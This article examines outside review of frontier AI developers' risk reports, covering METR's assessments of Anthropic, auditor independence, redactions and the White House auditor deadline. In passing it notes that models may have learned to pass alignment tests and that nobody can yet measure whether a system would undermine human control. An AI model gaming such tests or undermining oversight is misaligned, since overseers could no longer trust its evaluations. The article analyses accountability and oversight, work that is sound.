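Readers who want to check the evidence themselves often can't. Simula's researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Simula, some of these results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, very large amounts of computing power, or settings that it doesn't offer to the public. By the time Simula published its summary, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide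 to comply with a US export control order, so outsiders couldn't run them.

Readers have no more reason to believe a company's result that nobody else can reproduce than to believe its other statements, though the result may still be correct. Simula found similar practices across the industry. Outside verification is easier for models that anyone can download. METR, for example, has evaluated the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement.

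### How sure is the reviewer?

Financial auditors offer either limited or reasonable assurance, depending on how much work they do. Suppose a developer says it monitored 85% of its tests last month. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the staff responsible, look for odd jumps in the figures, and report that nothing had led her to believe the 85% was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, she would pick a sample of tests, find the monitoring log for each, and check whether staff could have altered the logs. She could then say that, in her opinion, the figure was right in all material respects.

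An auditor giving limited assurance reports that a modest search found no problem, while one giving reasonable assurance states a positive opinion about the figure. In either case, the auditor would not be saying that 85% is enough monitoring.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for AI companies. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information the company provides, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At level 2, they would see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for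 the leading developers.

An outside review today is therefore better at catching weak reasoning and honest mistakes than at catching a company that lies. METR acknowledged this about its own work in 2025, saying its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is much to audit yet. An accountant can check a company's profits against detailed rules about what counts as profit, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

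If she is right, a reviewer who agrees that a risk is "low" is giving something closer to a second opinion than an audit. That can be very useful, particularly if the reviewer is more skeptical than the developer, but both may be relying on the same unreliable test.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic calls external review of its risk reports an "experiment" because there are no well-established organizations or procedures for it. The RSP requires a full review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's leaders and oversight bodies decide whether a report is significantly redacted, although employees who see the complete version can object.

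The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time. Anthropic had METR review parts of that report anyway.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must know how evaluations of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with companies like itself. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic.

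Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report has enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They must also say whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether anything Anthropic removed is relevant to their disagreements. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

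These are fairly good protections for a reviewer's independence, but the rules give reviewers little power over the outcome. Anthropic promises to show them the report, but not the data behind it, and "expects" to spend some time on their questions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and may do so before the review is finished. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before its board considers a report, but doesn't yet require this.

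### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's access has varied widely between reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

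METR saw much more when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

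With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's private estimates with its public ones. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speedup was below a factor of two, the level at which its threshold applies. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

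Anthropic had given the public some warning, saying in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. But a reader told that the figure was "less than two" would probably assume it was further below two than 1.97, and nobody outside the company could have learned how close it was without a reviewer like METR. This is the clearest example so far of outside review correcting the impression left by a risk report.

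The correction was slow, though. METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after the July 15 cutoff for the models it assessed and five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true.

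On the same day, METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Most of its team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

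METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In informal polls, staff said they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check that evidence themselves. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

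That table is useful because it shows readers where they have to trust METR. But the redactions still turned what might have been a disclosure of Anthropic's data into an assurance from METR about what the data showed.

A committee of the British parliament sought more information. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. She also said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That agreement has some value because the company has seen the evidence, but it doesn't help readers who want to rely less on the company.

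Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it notes, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The difference could be because information about how to speed up AI research is probably more valuable to competitors than most information about misbehaving agents.

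### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, and compared them to regulators who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

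Some facts count in METR's favor. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It kept sole control of the methods and conclusions in its November work. It has also publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence in one risk report and questioned the company's position on the threshold in the next, both of which it could easily have avoided if it merely wanted to please Anthropic.

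Gyges is right about authority, however. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator for asking unwelcome questions. Even an honest evaluator might hesitate to make a criticism that could lead to losing the access it needs for future work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators should reduce dependence on one organization's judgment, and would make it more noticeable if Anthropic removed one.

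### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord in September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies set no dates when they signed, but the White House announced some on December 3.

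By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

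The auditor's job, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is "to monitor model safety". That could cover anything from reading a company's reports to testing its unreleased models. The article does not name any auditors or mention any requirement for them to publish their findings.

A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve. It could then truthfully say "We have hired an independent safety auditor" before the auditor had examined anything. Anthropic already has evaluators at work, but it's unclear whether one of them, METR, would count as an auditor it had "hired", since METR takes no payment.

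### What a reviewer's name is worth

Readers may assume that a reviewed report was approved. METR tries to prevent this by describing its access and the company's right to redact at the top of its reviews. But a company that cites a review can leave those details out. Anthropic could have written of its February report that "METR reviewed our analysis and agrees that the risk is very low". Both claims would have been accurate, but METR thought the analysis did not adequately support the conclusion.

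The label "independently reviewed" could plausibly reassure people more than it should, as audits and privacy policies often do. In the RSP, Anthropic says it wants reviewers' judgments to carry "significant weight in the eyes of the public". That is reasonable if the public learns what the reviewers concluded, but less so if it learns only who they were.

The weight a favorable review deserves depends on whether the reviewer would have noticed a problem. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a company is right to call its risk low. The table shows how confident she should be after a reviewer endorses the company's report. The last column assumes that the company privately asked three reviewers, who make mistakes independently, and published one endorsement if it got any.

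| What the reviewer did | Chance of endorsing if the risk is low | Chance of endorsing if the risk is high | Reader's confidence after one review | After the company chose from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked that the company followed its procedures | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Read the company's report | 95% | 60% | 86% | 81% |
| Examined the company's internal data | 95% | 10% | 97% | 94% |

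The figure for reading the report, for example, is (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60), or about 86%. The procedural check leaves the reader at 80% because the company would be equally likely to pass it whether the risk were high or low. If she mistook it for an examination of internal data, she would become 97% confident, having learned nothing about the risk.

Letting companies choose among reviewers does the most damage when the reviews are shallow, because at least one of three shallow reviewers will usually endorse the report even if the risk is high. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. METR's published criticisms suggest that Anthropic hasn't been suppressing unfavorable reviews, but readers would have more reason for confidence if Anthropic had no right to veto such reviews.

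A reviewer who carefully states the scope of a finding still can't control how others repeat it. METR limited its November finding to "well-specified tasks", since progress on open-ended work is much harder to measure. Within hours, AP (2026) dropped that qualification and summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which in this case made the news sound more alarming.
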